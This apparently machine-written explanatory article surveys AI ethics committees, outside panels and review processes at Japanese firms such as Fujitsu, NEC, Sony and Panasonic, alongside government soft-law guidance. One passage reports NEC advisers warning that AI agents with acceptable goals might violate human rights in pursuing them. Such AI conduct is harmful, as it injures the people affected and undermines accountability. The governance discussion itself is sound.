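# AI ethics boards at Japanese companies: Sony, Fujitsu, NEC, Hitachi, Panasonic, SoftBank, LY Corporation and NTT

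## What these bodies are and why Japanese companies formed them

An AI ethics board is a group that a company sets up to keep its use of artificial intelligence in line with values such as safety, fairness and privacy. Since 2018, large Japanese technology companies have published short statements of AI principles and created committees, panels or staff offices to apply them. These companies include the electronics groups Sony and Panasonic, the IT companies Fujitsu and NEC, the industrial group Hitachi, the telecom groups SoftBank and NTT, and LY Corporation, which runs the Yahoo! JAPAN portal and the LINE messaging app. Most of the public evidence about these bodies comes from the companies themselves.

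### Three forms, often combined

The eight companies use three kinds of body. An outside panel is a standing group of non-employees, such as professors and lawyers, that advises the company but does not manage AI projects. An internal committee of executives and staff, sometimes joined by invited outsiders, sets AI rules or reviews projects. A governance office is a permanent staff unit that writes the rules, trains employees and runs the reviews under a responsible executive.

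In some companies that executive is a chief AI officer (CAIO); NTT gives the risk side of the job to a "Co-CAIO". The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), a public body, argues for such a post in a guidebook for companies. It says AI raises problems of data rights, security, ethics and reputation at the same time, so companies need a response that spans departments.

One company can have several of these bodies. The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) collects its members' descriptions of their own arrangements, most recently in *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組* (2026) ("Member companies' initiatives on AI ethics"). Fujitsu's entry describes an AI Ethics Office, which trains employees and reviews AI business, inside a larger AI Integrity Center that controls AI risk across the group. An outside committee, which Fujitsu founded in 2019, evaluates the company's efforts,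 and Fujitsu reports the committee's discussions to its board of directors. At NEC, a company-wide regulation defines how the executive in charge of AI governance relates to the board of directors, the risk and compliance committee and an outside council of experts.

Advising on policy and deciding on individual projects are different powers. A panel that advises on policy might tell a company that its rules on facial recognition are too loose, but the company can choose whether to change them. A project review checks one AI product or contract for ethical and legal risk before it goes ahead, and whoever has the final say in that review can delay a sale, attach conditions or stop it. According to its JEITA entry, NEC checks for risk at three stages of a project (planning and proposal, design and development, operation and maintenance), while its outside council advises on AI governance as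 a whole. A company can therefore have a distinguished outside panel and still leave every decision on individual projects to its own employees.

### What the government asks for

Since before companies formed their boards, the Japanese government has mostly steered AI through soft law, meaning guidance that carries no penalty. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a peer-reviewed history of the government's approach, starts with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. In 2014 the cover of the society's journal showed a humanoid robot drawn as a young woman with a broom. Critics called it sexist, and the society set up an ethics committee. The committee's 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism, and its chair assured members that nobody planned to check their research against the guidelines.

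The first government-wide text was the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which a Cabinet Office council drafted and the government adopted on 29 March 2019. It is based on dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability, and contains seven principles: human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. It has no enforcement mechanism. Three months later the government adopted a national AI strategy, which *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* describes as a bargain in which the state would remove obstacles to AI, and companies would follow the Social Principles and regulate themselves.

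The best single explanation for the boards is probably that self-regulation requires somebody inside the company to do it. It cannot be the only explanation, because Sony published its AI ethics guidelines in 2018 and Fujitsu its "AI Commitment" in March 2019, before the strategy existed.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) then moved from values to management with its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles*, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022 and were also non-binding. NEC adopted their method, which METI calls agile governance. A company analyses its risks, sets goals, designs a management system, runs it, evaluates the results and begins again when technology or public expectations change.

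In April 2024 METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) merged these guidelines with two earlier MIC texts. The latest version of the merged document, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), is version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026. It covers companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their own business. It remains non-binding because, the ministries say, law changes more slowly than the technology and detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. They want top management to lead, and companies to designate responsible persons, keep records and explain their governance goals to outsiders. Their chapter on building AI governance does not call for an ethics board. They also warn that a company may lose business if society judges its efforts insufficient.

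The one statute in the series is the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed on 28 May 2025 and took full effect on 1 September 2025. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law-firm newsletter on Japan's AI legislation, only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies. It says that a business must try to actively use AI and must cooperate with government measures. The Act contains no penalties, but Article 16 provides for the state to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice. Press reports cited by the law firm suggest that the government may name the company in some cases.

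None of these texts requires an ethics board. The Social Principles and both sets of guidelines are not binding, and the duties in Article 7 do not include setting up an internal body. Another non-binding guideline, which the government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted under Article 13 of the Act on 19 December 2025, comes closest. It calls for disclosure, staff training, and management participation in monitoring and evaluation. A committee of executives is one obvious way to meet it, but a single responsible officer with a competent office could also do so.

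This may change. The second national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, commits the government to keep reviewing its AI rules, including the Act. Committees of both houses of the Diet had already asked the government to consider risk-based regulation if existing law could not deal with new dangers. The law firm One Asia Lawyers interpreted the Act as a first step toward stricter rules.

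Japanese companies that sell abroad have another reason to form an AI ethics body early. The European Union's AI Act can apply to them when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, and breaking it can lead to fines.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Some of the fullest public descriptions of these bodies are in companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire, the Hiroshima reporting framework. Since February 2025, companies have been able to use it to describe how they manage AI risks in light of a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the framework and publishes the answers online.

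The questionnaire has seven sections and 39 items, according to *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for companies that want to take part. One item covers the use of independent outside expertise to identify and evaluate risks. A company can respond by describing its outside panel, naming consultants or testers, or stating that it uses none.

By November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, among them Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine were Japanese, including five of the eight companies covered here: SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu, NTT and Hitachi. Sony, Panasonic and LY Corporation had not submitted one. MIC and METI counted 25 reports in March 2026, still with nine from Japan.

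Companies write their own answers, and the framework does not require the kind of audit that comes with certification to an international standard. Ema and colleagues advise companies to value honesty over perfection and to write "not yet implemented" where that is true. The telecom company KDDI told them that it used a generative AI model to draft its answers from public material and had employees check the drafts. The OECD expects companies to update their reports every year and may remove reports that they neglect. But when a company updates its report, the old version disappears from the site, so outsiders cannot easily see whether the company turned one year's promise into a working procedure the next. A Hiroshima report is therefore about as strong as evidence as a company's sustainability report, with the advantage that every participant answers the same questions.

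### Company staff on the government's councils

The people who run these bodies also help write the guidance the bodies apply. MIC's standing council on AI, the Conference toward AI Network Society, has an AI Governance Study Group under it. The study group does the main work on the *AI Guidelines for Business* and the council approves the changes, according to a secretariat paper, *令和７年度の活動について* (AIネットワーク社会推進会議, 2026). The Cabinet Office also has an expert panel on AI strategy.

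The table draws on two membership lists. AIネットワーク社会推進会議's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025) covers both MIC bodies as of 1 November 2025. 内閣府's undated *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿* covers the Cabinet Office panel.

| Company | Member and post | Government body |
|---|---|---|
| Sony | Imada, head of the AI Governance Office | MIC council |
| Sony | Kitano, chief technology fellow | Cabinet Office panel |
| Fujitsu | Furuta, chairman of the board | MIC council |
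| Fujitsu | Arahori, head of the AI Integrity Center | MIC study group |
| SoftBank | Urano, head of the AI Governance Promotion Office | MIC study group |
| NEC | Endo, special adviser (also a vice-chair of the business federation Keidanren) | MIC council |
| NEC | Chiba, senior specialist in the AI services division | MIC study group |
| NEC | Naganuma, senior specialist in the CDO Office | Cabinet Office panel |

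NTT Data, an NTT group company, has its president on the council and its chief risk officer on the study group. Companies do not have a majority on either MIC body. They hold 11 of the study group's 32 seats, counting the Japanese arms of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Facebook. University researchers hold the most seats, and a national federation of housewives' associations has one.

Members in these seats can influence the text. *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (総務省・経済産業省, 2026), the ministries' slides for the joint online meeting of 12 March 2026, lists members' opinions and a survey of businesses among the sources for the update. Imada, Arahori, Urano and Chiba all attended that meeting, according to the minutes (AIネットワーク社会推進会議, 2026). Version 1.2 came out less than three weeks later.

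The argument for this arrangement is that companies have practical knowledge, while an official who has never run a project review will struggle to write useful advice on one. MIC and METI explain that they had academics, consumers and companies study the guidelines together, rather than letting the government lead alone, to make the result effective and valid. In 2021 the MIC council, AIネットワーク社会推進会議, asked eight businesses, including Sony, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu, how they organised responsibility, training and product reviews. It published the answers in *AIガバナンスに関する取組事例* (2021), a collection of case studies from which other companies could learn.

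The objection is that the companies help shape their own rules. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* calls the whole national process "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to put off regulation. Its evidence is that the same experts sat on one committee after another, and that the committees produced broad principles with few definitions and no means of enforcement. One committee member said in an interview that the drafters had kept the text abstract so that people from different fields could agree on it.

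The paper criticizes the state, drawing on official documents and three interviews from 2021. Neither the paper nor the membership lists show that Sony's or Fujitsu's staff weakened any particular clause. But the worry also applies to companies, because a company that helps write voluntary guidance and already complies with it has little reason to ask for a binding rule.

### How far the practice has spread

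AI principles are now common among Japan's large electronics companies, but fewer have ethics boards. JEITA's February 2026 compilation, which follows an October 2022 edition (JEITA, 2022), covers 11 members: OKI, JVCKenwood, Sony, Toshiba, NEC, Microsoft, Panasonic, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric and Ricoh. All 11 have AI principles or a policy under another name, but only the entries for Fujitsu, NEC and Panasonic mention a committee or an outside panel. Toshiba's entry, for example, describes quality assurance: guidelines for AI quality, "quality cards" that show customers the results, and a system to keep a model's performance from declining after launch.

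The count of three out of 11 is too low. Sony and Hitachi also have internal committees, but their entries still cite 2021 sustainability reports and omit them. The 11 are not a representative sample of Japanese business either, since the compilation features members that had something to report.

Smaller companies have formed such bodies too. ExaWizards (2023), a Tokyo company that develops AI services for other businesses, announced a five-member committee of experts in December 2023. The company cited as background the rules then being prepared in Japan and Europe, and the anxiety that badly used AI can cause. The committee meets twice a year and is outside the company's organisation. It recommends criteria for judging whether each product and project is suitable, and ways to apply them. It can also take its recommendations to the board of directors. The committee is therefore closer to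 individual projects than a panel that discusses only general policy, but the announcement does not give it the power to approve or reject them.

Its independence has limits. One of the five members is an outside director of ExaWizards and another is an adviser to the company. A third, Keio University law professor Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, also sits on the MIC council that approves changes to the *AI Guidelines for Business*.

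## Fujitsu and NEC: panels of outside experts

Fujitsu and NEC both sell IT systems to companies and governments, and each has had a standing panel of outside experts since 2019. Both panels advise on policy, while employees decide whether projects go ahead. The public can learn more about Fujitsu's panel, because the company publishes the panel members' names and a long account of their advice.

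### Fujitsu's AI Commitment

Fujitsu published its AI principles, the Fujitsu Group AI Commitment, on 13 March 2019. On its governance page, Fujitsu lists five points:

- AI should create value for customers and society.
- It should be human-centric.
- It should help to make society sustainable.
- It should respect and support people's own decisions.
- Fujitsu should treat transparency and accountability for AI as a corporate responsibility.

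The Commitment draws on the work of AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI, which Fujitsu's European laboratory joined as a founding member in 2018. AI4People took four principles from biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. It added a fifth for AI, explainability, as Fujitsu shows in slides for a government study group. Explainability here means that people can understand the grounds for an AI system's decision, trace the cause when a decision looks wrong, and have a third party audit the system if a legal problem arises.

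Fujitsu borrowed the principles to make its own more objective. In its entry for JEITA, the company explains that ethics must not be self-righteous.

Fujitsu borrowed loosely, though. Its last two points closely match autonomy and explainability, and its points on value and sustainability cover doing good, but neither justice nor avoiding harm has its own heading. This is odd, since about half of the 16 AI failures listed in Fujitsu's March 2023 slides involve discrimination, such as a hiring tool that disadvantaged women and a kidney test that underestimated the risk to Black patients. Fujitsu's later internal rules cover fairness in more detail.

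### The external committee

The Fujitsu Group External Advisory Committee on AI Ethics was founded and first met on 30 September 2019. Fujitsu (2019) gave the committee four subjects: the group's AI sales and technology, the effects of AI on employees, customers and the public, ways to advance safe and human-centric AI, and the AI Commitment. The Commitment was six months old by then, so the committee could criticise it but had no part in drafting it.

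The chair is Junichi Tsujii, a specialist in natural language processing at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute. The current member list has the same six people as the 2019 list.

| Member | Field | Post in 2019 | Current post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junichi Tsujii (chair) | AI and language processing | Director of AIST's AI research center | AIST fellow |
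| Yuko Kimijima | Intellectual property law | Professor at Keio University, attorney | The same |
| Hiroko Kuniya | Journalism, sustainable development | Trustee of Tokyo University of the Arts | The same |
| Takanori Takebe | Regenerative medicine | Professor at Tokyo Medical and Dental University | Professor at the University of Osaka |
| Kumiko Bandou | Consumer administration | President of the Japan Legal Support Center | Governor of the Japanese Red Cross Society |
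| Takakazu Yumoto | Ecology | Director of Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute | Professor emeritus at Kyoto University |

Yumoto's status is the only difference. In 2019 he was an "invited expert", and by April 2023 Fujitsu counted him as a full member.

Only Tsujii is an AI specialist. Fujitsu chose the others because it thinks AI experts alone cannot judge questions of human rights, law and society. Bandou, for example, once headed the government's Consumer Affairs Agency, and Kuniya presented a current affairs programme on the public broadcaster NHK for 23 years.

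The stable membership has given the six time to learn how a large IT company works, but after seven years they are partly evaluating the results of their own advice. Kimijima also works with Fujitsu in another role. She helped arrange a joint course on AI ethics at Keio University in 2022, which Fujitsu presents as one of the committee's benefits.

The committee meets twice a year, and Fujitsu describes the first eight meetings in a white paper published in December 2023. In early 2020 the members discussed AI that monitors employees' mental health and concluded that a company should not rely on the AI's predictions without the judgment of psychologists or doctors. Later that year they discussed patients' data and the gap between large hospitals, which can afford AI-assisted treatment, and small ones, which cannot. Yumoto lectured on biodiversity and greenwashing in September 2022. In February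 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the members urged Fujitsu to help improve the public's understanding of AI.

Some of these subjects have little to do with anything Fujitsu might have to refuse to sell, because Fujitsu set up the committee to evaluate the company's approach as a whole. According to the white paper, the committee does not review individual AI systems.

According to the white paper, Fujitsu's president and other executives attend the committee's meetings as observers. The current governance page mentions the CEO and the non-executive chairman. After each meeting, the company, rather than the committee, summarizes the discussion and recommendations and shares the summary with the board of directors. At the much smaller ExaWizards, the outside committee can take its recommendations to the board itself.

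Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains the company's answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire. When asked whether it uses independent outside experts to identify and assess risks, Fujitsu named AISI, apparently the Japan AI Safety Institute. It mentioned its own committee in answer to a different question, about sharing information with outsiders.

### How advice became a project review

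The white paper pairs the committee's recommendations with Fujitsu's responses, so readers can see how the company put some of the advice into practice. Fujitsu says the paper contains only "some opinions" from the meetings, so outsiders cannot work out how often the company ignored its experts.

At the meeting in early 2020, the members told Fujitsu to distinguish clearly between fields where it was ethical to provide AI and fields where it was not. They also wanted a rule against using AI where it would clearly do harm. Fujitsu responded with its "Basic Policy for AI Ethics", which it wrote in fiscal 2022, at least two years later. The policy permits only uses that do not violate human rights, and Fujitsu expects employees to treat it as a minimum standard.

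Yet Fujitsu also describes the policy as an aid to decisions rather than a strongly binding rule. It argues that small differences in how a customer uses a system can change the ethical judgment, so a strict rule might ban AI that would greatly benefit society. That is reasonable for borderline cases, but the policy is weaker than what the members asked for. The firmest rule on Fujitsu's current governance page is that the company stops developing or using any AI system that the EU's AI Act would prohibit.

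The committee's advice on project review had a clearer result. At the time, Fujitsu's lawyers checked sensitive AI systems for ethical problems while reviewing the contracts, and a few departments that handled a lot of AI ran their own reviews. Other projects could go ahead without an ethics review. In February 2022 the committee suggested appointing an "AI Ethics Leader" in each department. In September 2022 it called for a clearance process in which projects would go through specific checks and need permission to move to the next stage.

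By December 2023 Fujitsu had introduced what it calls AI Risk Categorization, which was mandatory for all of the group's AI systems in Japan. It worked as follows:

1. At the planning stage, the project manager, often a salesperson or systems engineer, fills in a sheet of questions about risk.
2. If the answers put the project in the low-risk class, it goes ahead with a self-check sheet.
3. If they put it in the middle-risk or high-risk class, the manager must consult an internal working group on "human centric AI", which brings together staff from technology, law, sustainability and other departments.
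4. The working group suggests ways to reduce the risk. If serious risks remain, it may judge that the business cannot continue and send the project back for reconsideration.
5. Projects that pass use the self-check sheet again during development and operation, because a change of specification or use can create new risks.

An example from Fujitsu shows why the use of an AI system matters more than the technology. A system that grades apples from photographs is harmless when a farmer uses it to sort their own crop, but if an agricultural association uses it to rank farmers, it may treat some unfairly and leave them without an explanation.

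The person who filled in the sheet usually wanted the project to go ahead, which weakened the process. A manager who overlooked or played down a risk could keep the project from reaching the working group. Fujitsu accepted this weakness for the sake of speed. It had offered more than 6,000 AI services since 2019, and argued that fully reviewing harmless ones would be excessive.

The review seems to have become stricter since then. According to its current governance page, Fujitsu requires every AI business to pass an "AI Ethics Check" by employees from its technology, business development, human rights and legal departments. They reject any business that cannot reduce the risks they identify. Outside Japan, regional AI Ethics Leaders run their own checks, so the committee's 2022 idea continues in a different form. Neither the governance page nor the Hiroshima report gives the number of projects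 Fujitsu has rejected, so it is hard to know whether the company uses its power to refuse.

The committee probably did more to extend an existing review to the whole company than to create a new one, which is still a substantial effect for a group that meets twice a year. Fujitsu credits the committee's suggestions, but the company had founded the working group in 2020, before the committee called for clearance. METI had also announced its guidelines on AI governance in July 2021, and the EU was already preparing a law that sorted AI by risk.

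### The AI Ethics Office

The committee cannot run a review process, so Fujitsu needed permanent staff. Fujitsu announced the AI Ethics and Governance Office on 28 January 2022 (Fujitsu, 2022). The office opened on 1 February under Junichi Arahori, who had helped draft the AI Commitment. It reported directly to the president.

In a 2022 interview on Fujitsu's blog, *AI ethics governance makes a prosperous future*, Arahori said the company did not want to leave responsibility for ethics to researchers and business teams alone, and that management had to understand the subject well enough to speak about it. He also thought one set of strict rules would be inefficient for a company that sells software, services and system integration to many industries.

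In 2023, Fujitsu issued guidelines on generative AI to all employees. They encourage employees to use it, with measures to reduce the risks, rather than restricting it uniformly. Legal departments usually want strict rules and business units want loose ones, but Fujitsu says it settled the matter quickly because its executives had already been involved in AI ethics.

Fujitsu later shortened the office's name to AI Ethics Office and placed the office under the group-wide AI Integrity Center, at least one level further from the president than in 2022. The office may not have lost influence, because Arahori now heads the center.

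In March 2026 Fujitsu published version 1.1 of the white paper. The company says it updated the paper in response to advances in AI technology, and that the new version includes the committee's latest recommendations and Fujitsu's own initiatives. The first version covered meetings only up to February 2023.

### NEC's principles and chain of responsibility

NEC sells facial recognition and other biometric systems, which carry obvious human rights risks. In October 2018 it created a Digital Trust Business Strategy Division, staffed by specialists in law, ethics and technology. The division's guiding idea was "Human Rights by Design", according to *NEC creates division to formulate and apply human rights strategy*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update. NEC wanted to extend "privacy by design", in which engineers build in privacy from the start, to all human rights.

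The division drafted the NEC Group AI and Human Rights Principles, which NEC published in April 2019. The seven principles are fairness, privacy, transparency, responsibility to explain, proper utilization, AI and talent development, and dialogue with multiple stakeholders. Fairness and privacy come first, while neither has a heading in Fujitsu's Commitment. This difference makes sense because NEC sells facial recognition products.

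NEC describes its line of responsibility for AI in *AI and Human Rights*, a page of its sustainability reporting. The board of directors oversees a Risk Control and Compliance Committee, which directs the Chief Digital Officer (CDO), the executive in charge of AI governance. Under the CDO, the Digital Trust Strategy Office manages the internal rules that executives and employees must follow and works with other departments on each project's risks from planning to operation.

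The office works with other parts of NEC. According to the company's *AI Governance*, business divisions handle the products and services, while staff departments for law, human rights, privacy, quality and security manage the risks. A salesperson's own assessment of a product should therefore not be the only one.

NEC says it matches its measures to the severity of the human rights risk. Fujitsu states that it has the power to reject a project. Neither NEC page describes such a power or gives a procedure for refusing business, though NEC may well refuse some.

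NEC also reports little about its results. In fiscal 2025, 97% of employees completed the annual online course, but that figure measures attendance, not the quality of decisions. The company's three goals for that year were to strengthen governance as laws changed, continue talking to stakeholders and respond better to new risks. Its goals for fiscal 2026 are worded identically, and they are too vague for anyone to show clearly whether NEC has met them.

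### The Digital Trust Advisory Council

NEC's outside panel, the Digital Trust Advisory Council, is best dated to 2019. NEC states that the council has met twice a year since then. Some of its English reports date the council to "fiscal 2020", which can be consistent with 2019 because NEC's English pages name a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends. They place meetings of July 2024 and March 2025 in fiscal 2025, so fiscal 2020 began in April 2019. Under the usual Japanese system, which names the year after its start, fiscal 2020 would begin a year later. NEC had announced plans for an "External Expert Council" along with the new division in October 2018.

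The CDO convenes the council. According to NEC, the members are experts in legal systems, human rights, privacy and ethics, but the company's page on AI and human rights gives no names and mentions no chair. The council's independence is therefore hard to judge, because readers cannot check, for instance, whether a member has a research contract with NEC or has ever criticised facial recognition. NEC has no general objection to naming its advisers, since it identifies the outside members of another panel in its publication *Sustainability Advisory Committee*.

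NEC does publish summaries of the advice. In July 2024 the council discussed the human rights risks of selling AI and biometric authentication worldwide. The members advised NEC to study each country's constitution, wider legal system and culture, as well as its laws on data and AI. They also wanted head office to take an active part in governing local subsidiaries and to have a way to gather information and respond quickly after an incident.

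The other half of that meeting covered how NEC should present these businesses to the public. The members said that Japanese audiences care about solving social problems, while Europeans and Americans tend to put individual values first, and they advised the company to adapt its services and messages accordingly. This advice is useful for a global company, but it concerns public relations more than limits on what NEC sells.

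In March 2025 the council discussed AI agents, systems that choose and carry out their own steps toward a goal. Members warned that people could become figureheads who take the blame for results AI produced. They also pointed out that an agent with an acceptable goal might still violate human rights in how it pursued that goal. When several agents work together, they said, companies need to settle who is responsible for a failure. NEC reports that it has assessed the risks of agents and looked into countermeasures.

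Civil society groups have raised the harder question of whether NEC's biometric business should supply certain customers at all. They have objected to its role in HART (Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology), a US Department of Homeland Security database of fingerprints, faces and other biometric data, and to its sales of surveillance technology in Latin America.

NEC's summaries of the 2024 and 2025 meetings do not show that the council considered either case. They mention no customer or contract, and in its published advice on biometrics the council assumes that the business will continue. Its advice on local subsidiaries is the most relevant, because it would apply to sales in Latin America, but NEC does not connect it to any sale there.

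## Sony, Panasonic and Hitachi: committees inside the company

Sony, Panasonic and Hitachi review AI products through committees of their own staff, whereas Fujitsu's outside panel does not review individual systems. Outsiders can learn less about the committees' members than about the members of Fujitsu's panel, and the three companies' documents do not make clear who can stop a product.

### Sony's guidelines

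Sony released the Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines in September 2018 and updated them in March 2019 to match a new statement of the company's purpose and values. They apply to every officer and employee who uses AI or does research on it. A year before the release, Sony had joined the Partnership on AI, an international forum of companies and non-profit groups. Sony Group (2022) says it was the first Japanese member. Sony consulted the forum's tenets, among other texts, for the guidelines.

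The guidelines have seven headings. In *Sony Group AI Ethics Activity*, Masahiro Fujita, then a senior researcher at Sony, set out what reviewers should look for in a project under each one.

| Heading | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Supporting Creative Life Styles and Building a Better Society | A purpose that society can accept |
| Stakeholder Engagement | Openness about possible harms as well as benefits |
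| Provision of Trusted Products and Services | Protection against recognition errors, misuse, injury and security flaws |
| Privacy Protection | Protection of personal data, including against attacks and leaks |
| Respect for Fairness | Checks for bias on sensitive attributes, and care for different groups of people |
| Pursuit of Transparency | A description of the data and model, and the grounds for the AI's decisions |
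| The Evolution of AI and Ongoing Education | Development of the technology and of people who can build and use it |

None of the headings names a use that Sony rules out. Three months earlier, Google had promised in its own principles not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, according to S&T Office Tokyo's *Sony sets out AI ethical guidelines*. Sony's wording leaves more to judgment, so it matters who decides whether society can accept a product's purpose.

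### Sony's AI Ethics Committee

Sony founded its AI Ethics Committee in 2019. The CEO names the chair and delegates authority to that person, who reports to the CEO and picks the other members of a steering committee. Below the steering committee, working members run groups that include staff from the business units and head office departments, and a governance office acts as secretariat.

Sony told the communications ministry (MIC) that a senior executive chairs the committee, according to the MIC council's 2021 case studies. It did not name the chair there or in the slides that Sony Group presented to the Cabinet Office in 2023.

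Sony's committee does not seem to have outside members. Nikkei Asia's *Sony to review ethics of AI products to avoid social bias* (2020) reported that the CEO appoints the members from existing staff. Sony takes advice from outside experts, but its slides list this under external cooperation, separately from the committee.

This arrangement gives the chair direct access to the company's top management. It also makes the committee dependent on the CEO, who is responsible for selling the products the committee reviews.

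### How Sony reviews a product

Sony assessed the risks of its first robot dog, AIBO, as part of quality assurance in 1999, and used that experience for the new aibo in 2018. In 2019 it adopted a policy of assessing all AI-related products, and in 2021 it made the assessment part of the quality management system of its electronics business.

Each electronics business unit has its own assessors, who check products against the guidelines at points from planning and development to mass production and release, alongside existing checks on law, privacy, security and human rights. According to earlier slides from Sony, this can require a note on conditions of use and likely recognition errors, a "model card" on performance and a "data card" on the data's source. Developers should also keep logs so that Sony can trace the cause of an incident, explain who was responsible and, if necessary, apologise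 and pay compensation.

The AI Ethics Committee then checks the assessment and gives feedback. It can recommend ways to reduce a risk and, in some cases, recommend that the business unit cancel the project.

Toshikazu Imada of Sony described the early difficulties to an industry study group in April 2021 (JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #13* (2021)). Sony could not yet assess everything the policy covered, so it ranked products by risk and ran pilots, and it had not worked out how to audit finished products. A product whose AI Sony retrained was supposed to go back through the planning stage. Where Sony used another company's recognition software, it would test the final product and either ask the supplier for improvements or explain the software's limits to customers.

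Imada said the assessments should catch early any risks of public criticism, lawsuits and brand damage. Those are mostly risks to Sony, although they often overlap with risks to customers. Sony also wanted to keep the workload light and avoid hindering innovation.

Sony completed more than 100 assessments in 2022, so the process was in regular use. The company did not say how many AI products it had or how many assessments led to a change.

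Starting with electronics also left a gap in the review. Fujita's slides list preliminary screening of mortgage applications among Sony's uses of AI, and an unfair decision there could keep someone from buying a home. In 2023, Sony was still describing finance and entertainment as the next steps for the review.

### Can Sony's committee stop a product?

In December 2020 Nikkei reported that Sony would begin screening AI products in spring 2021 and would improve or stop developing any that failed. According to Nikkei's *Is that artificial intelligence ethical* (2020), the committee itself would "have the power to halt development". Sony could drop products late in development and recall ones it had already sold.

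Sony's own documents support only part of this. They confirm the screening, and Sony's research arm wrote in May 2021 that the company had announced it. But Sony told MIC that the committee could *recommend* cancellation, and the 2023 slides describe the committee's job as deliberating in advance and providing "necessary recommendations and support". Neither document mentions a binding veto or a recall.

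It is safer to treat the committee as an influential adviser. A business unit would find it hard to ignore a senior executive who acts on the CEO's authority, which might include the power to stop a project. But Sony does not say that it does, and it has not reported a case in which the committee recommended cancelling one.

### Sony's governance office and global head of AI ethics

The committee's secretariat was first called the AI Collaboration Office, then the AI Ethics Office, which Sony set up in 2021, and later the AI Governance Office. Imada appears as head of the AI Ethics Office in a government membership list of 6 December 2024 and as head of the AI Governance Office in the list of 7 March 2025, so Sony changed the name between those dates.

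"Governance" is a broader word than "ethics", and the office's work may have broadened too, but the lists show only that the same person stayed in charge. Besides working on products for sale, Sony's ethics staff help set the rules for Enterprise LLM, an internal chat tool that had 50,000 active users across 210 group companies in August 2025, according to an article by Sony staff in New Breeze (2025).

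Alice Xiang, a lawyer and statistician, is the best-known person in Sony's AI ethics work. She joined the research company Sony AI in 2021 and later became Sony's Global Head of AI Ethics. Sony AI (2025) says she oversees AI ethics governance across all of Sony's business units. Sony AI still gave her that title on 11 December 2025, but it is unclear whether she holds the post a year later. Sony does not explain how she and Imada divide the work, and does not name either as the committee's chair.

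Xiang has acknowledged the limits of project reviews, writing in Sony AI's *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021) that no simple checklist would ever capture all the relevant concerns. To test a system for bias, for example, reviewers need to know which demographic groups the people in the data belong to, but privacy and anti-discrimination law can make that information hard to collect. Sony's guidelines require both privacy and fairness but do not rank them. Sony AI has since released a set of images of people, collected with their consent, that developers can use to test computer vision systems for bias.

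### Panasonic's committee and principles

Panasonic founded its AI Ethics Committee in April 2019, three years before it had AI principles. It released the principles in April 2022, according to Panasonic's *Using Scalable and Responsible AI to Contribute to Lifelong Health* (2023). The company's 2026 sustainability data book gives only the year Panasonic "established and published" them, so it may have adopted them internally and published them at different times.

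JEITA lists the five principles:

- creating a better life and society
- design, development and verification for safety
- respecting human rights and fairness
- transparency and accountability
- protecting customers' privacy

According to *AI Ethics*, a chapter of Panasonic's data book, the Group chief technology officer (CTO) set up the committee within the holding company and, as of April 2026, leads the group's AI ethics work as head of AI operations. The chapter names neither the CTO nor the committee's chair, and it does not say whether they are the same person.

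The members of Panasonic's committee are employees responsible for AI ethics and people from related departments. Panasonic mentions no outside members. Its operating companies, whose businesses range from batteries to air conditioning, each have their own AI ethics staff who work with the committee.

Panasonic's organisation chart includes Panasonic Automotive Systems, which Panasonic no longer controls. Funds managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo have held 80% of the company since December 2024. Panasonic says the two sides will continue to work together on AI ethics. The holding company can presumably advise Panasonic Automotive Systems, but it can no longer issue orders as a majority owner.

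### How Panasonic checks for risk

Panasonic introduced a risk assessment system in November 2022 for products and services that use AI. The operating companies assess their own products, and the committee collects the results through a group-wide risk check system and an employee survey. If the committee finds a high risk, it sets up a review team or has several divisions deal with the problem together.

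The committee proposes countermeasures when a project is extremely high-risk or a risk has already become apparent. It reports them to its chair and the operating company, then helps the company carry them out.

The operating company probably makes the final decision, because it develops the product and the data book gives the committee no power to stop a project. Sony's committee, by contrast, can at least recommend cancellation. Panasonic's committee may do the same informally, but its published procedure is written as if the project will continue with changes.

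The first assessment also matters because the committee can only send a review team to a risk that an operating company has reported or that shows up in the survey. Central staff may struggle to notice a mistaken answer about a product they have never seen, although JEITA's description of risk checks "at development sites" suggests that some checking happens closer to the work.

Panasonic's 2026 data book gives no figures for products checked, high-risk cases or projects changed, although the company reported in 2023 that employees had used its internal AI assistant about 700,000 times. Since Panasonic also sells facial recognition systems to Japanese airports, even one worked example of a review would be more informative than the number of employees who took a course.

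### Hitachi's principles

Hitachi published its AI principles on 22 February 2021 with a white paper, *社会イノベーション事業に AI を活用するための日立の AI 倫理への取り組み* ("Hitachi's AI ethics initiatives for using AI in its Social Innovation Business"). "Social Innovation Business" is the company's name for its work on energy, transport and other infrastructure.

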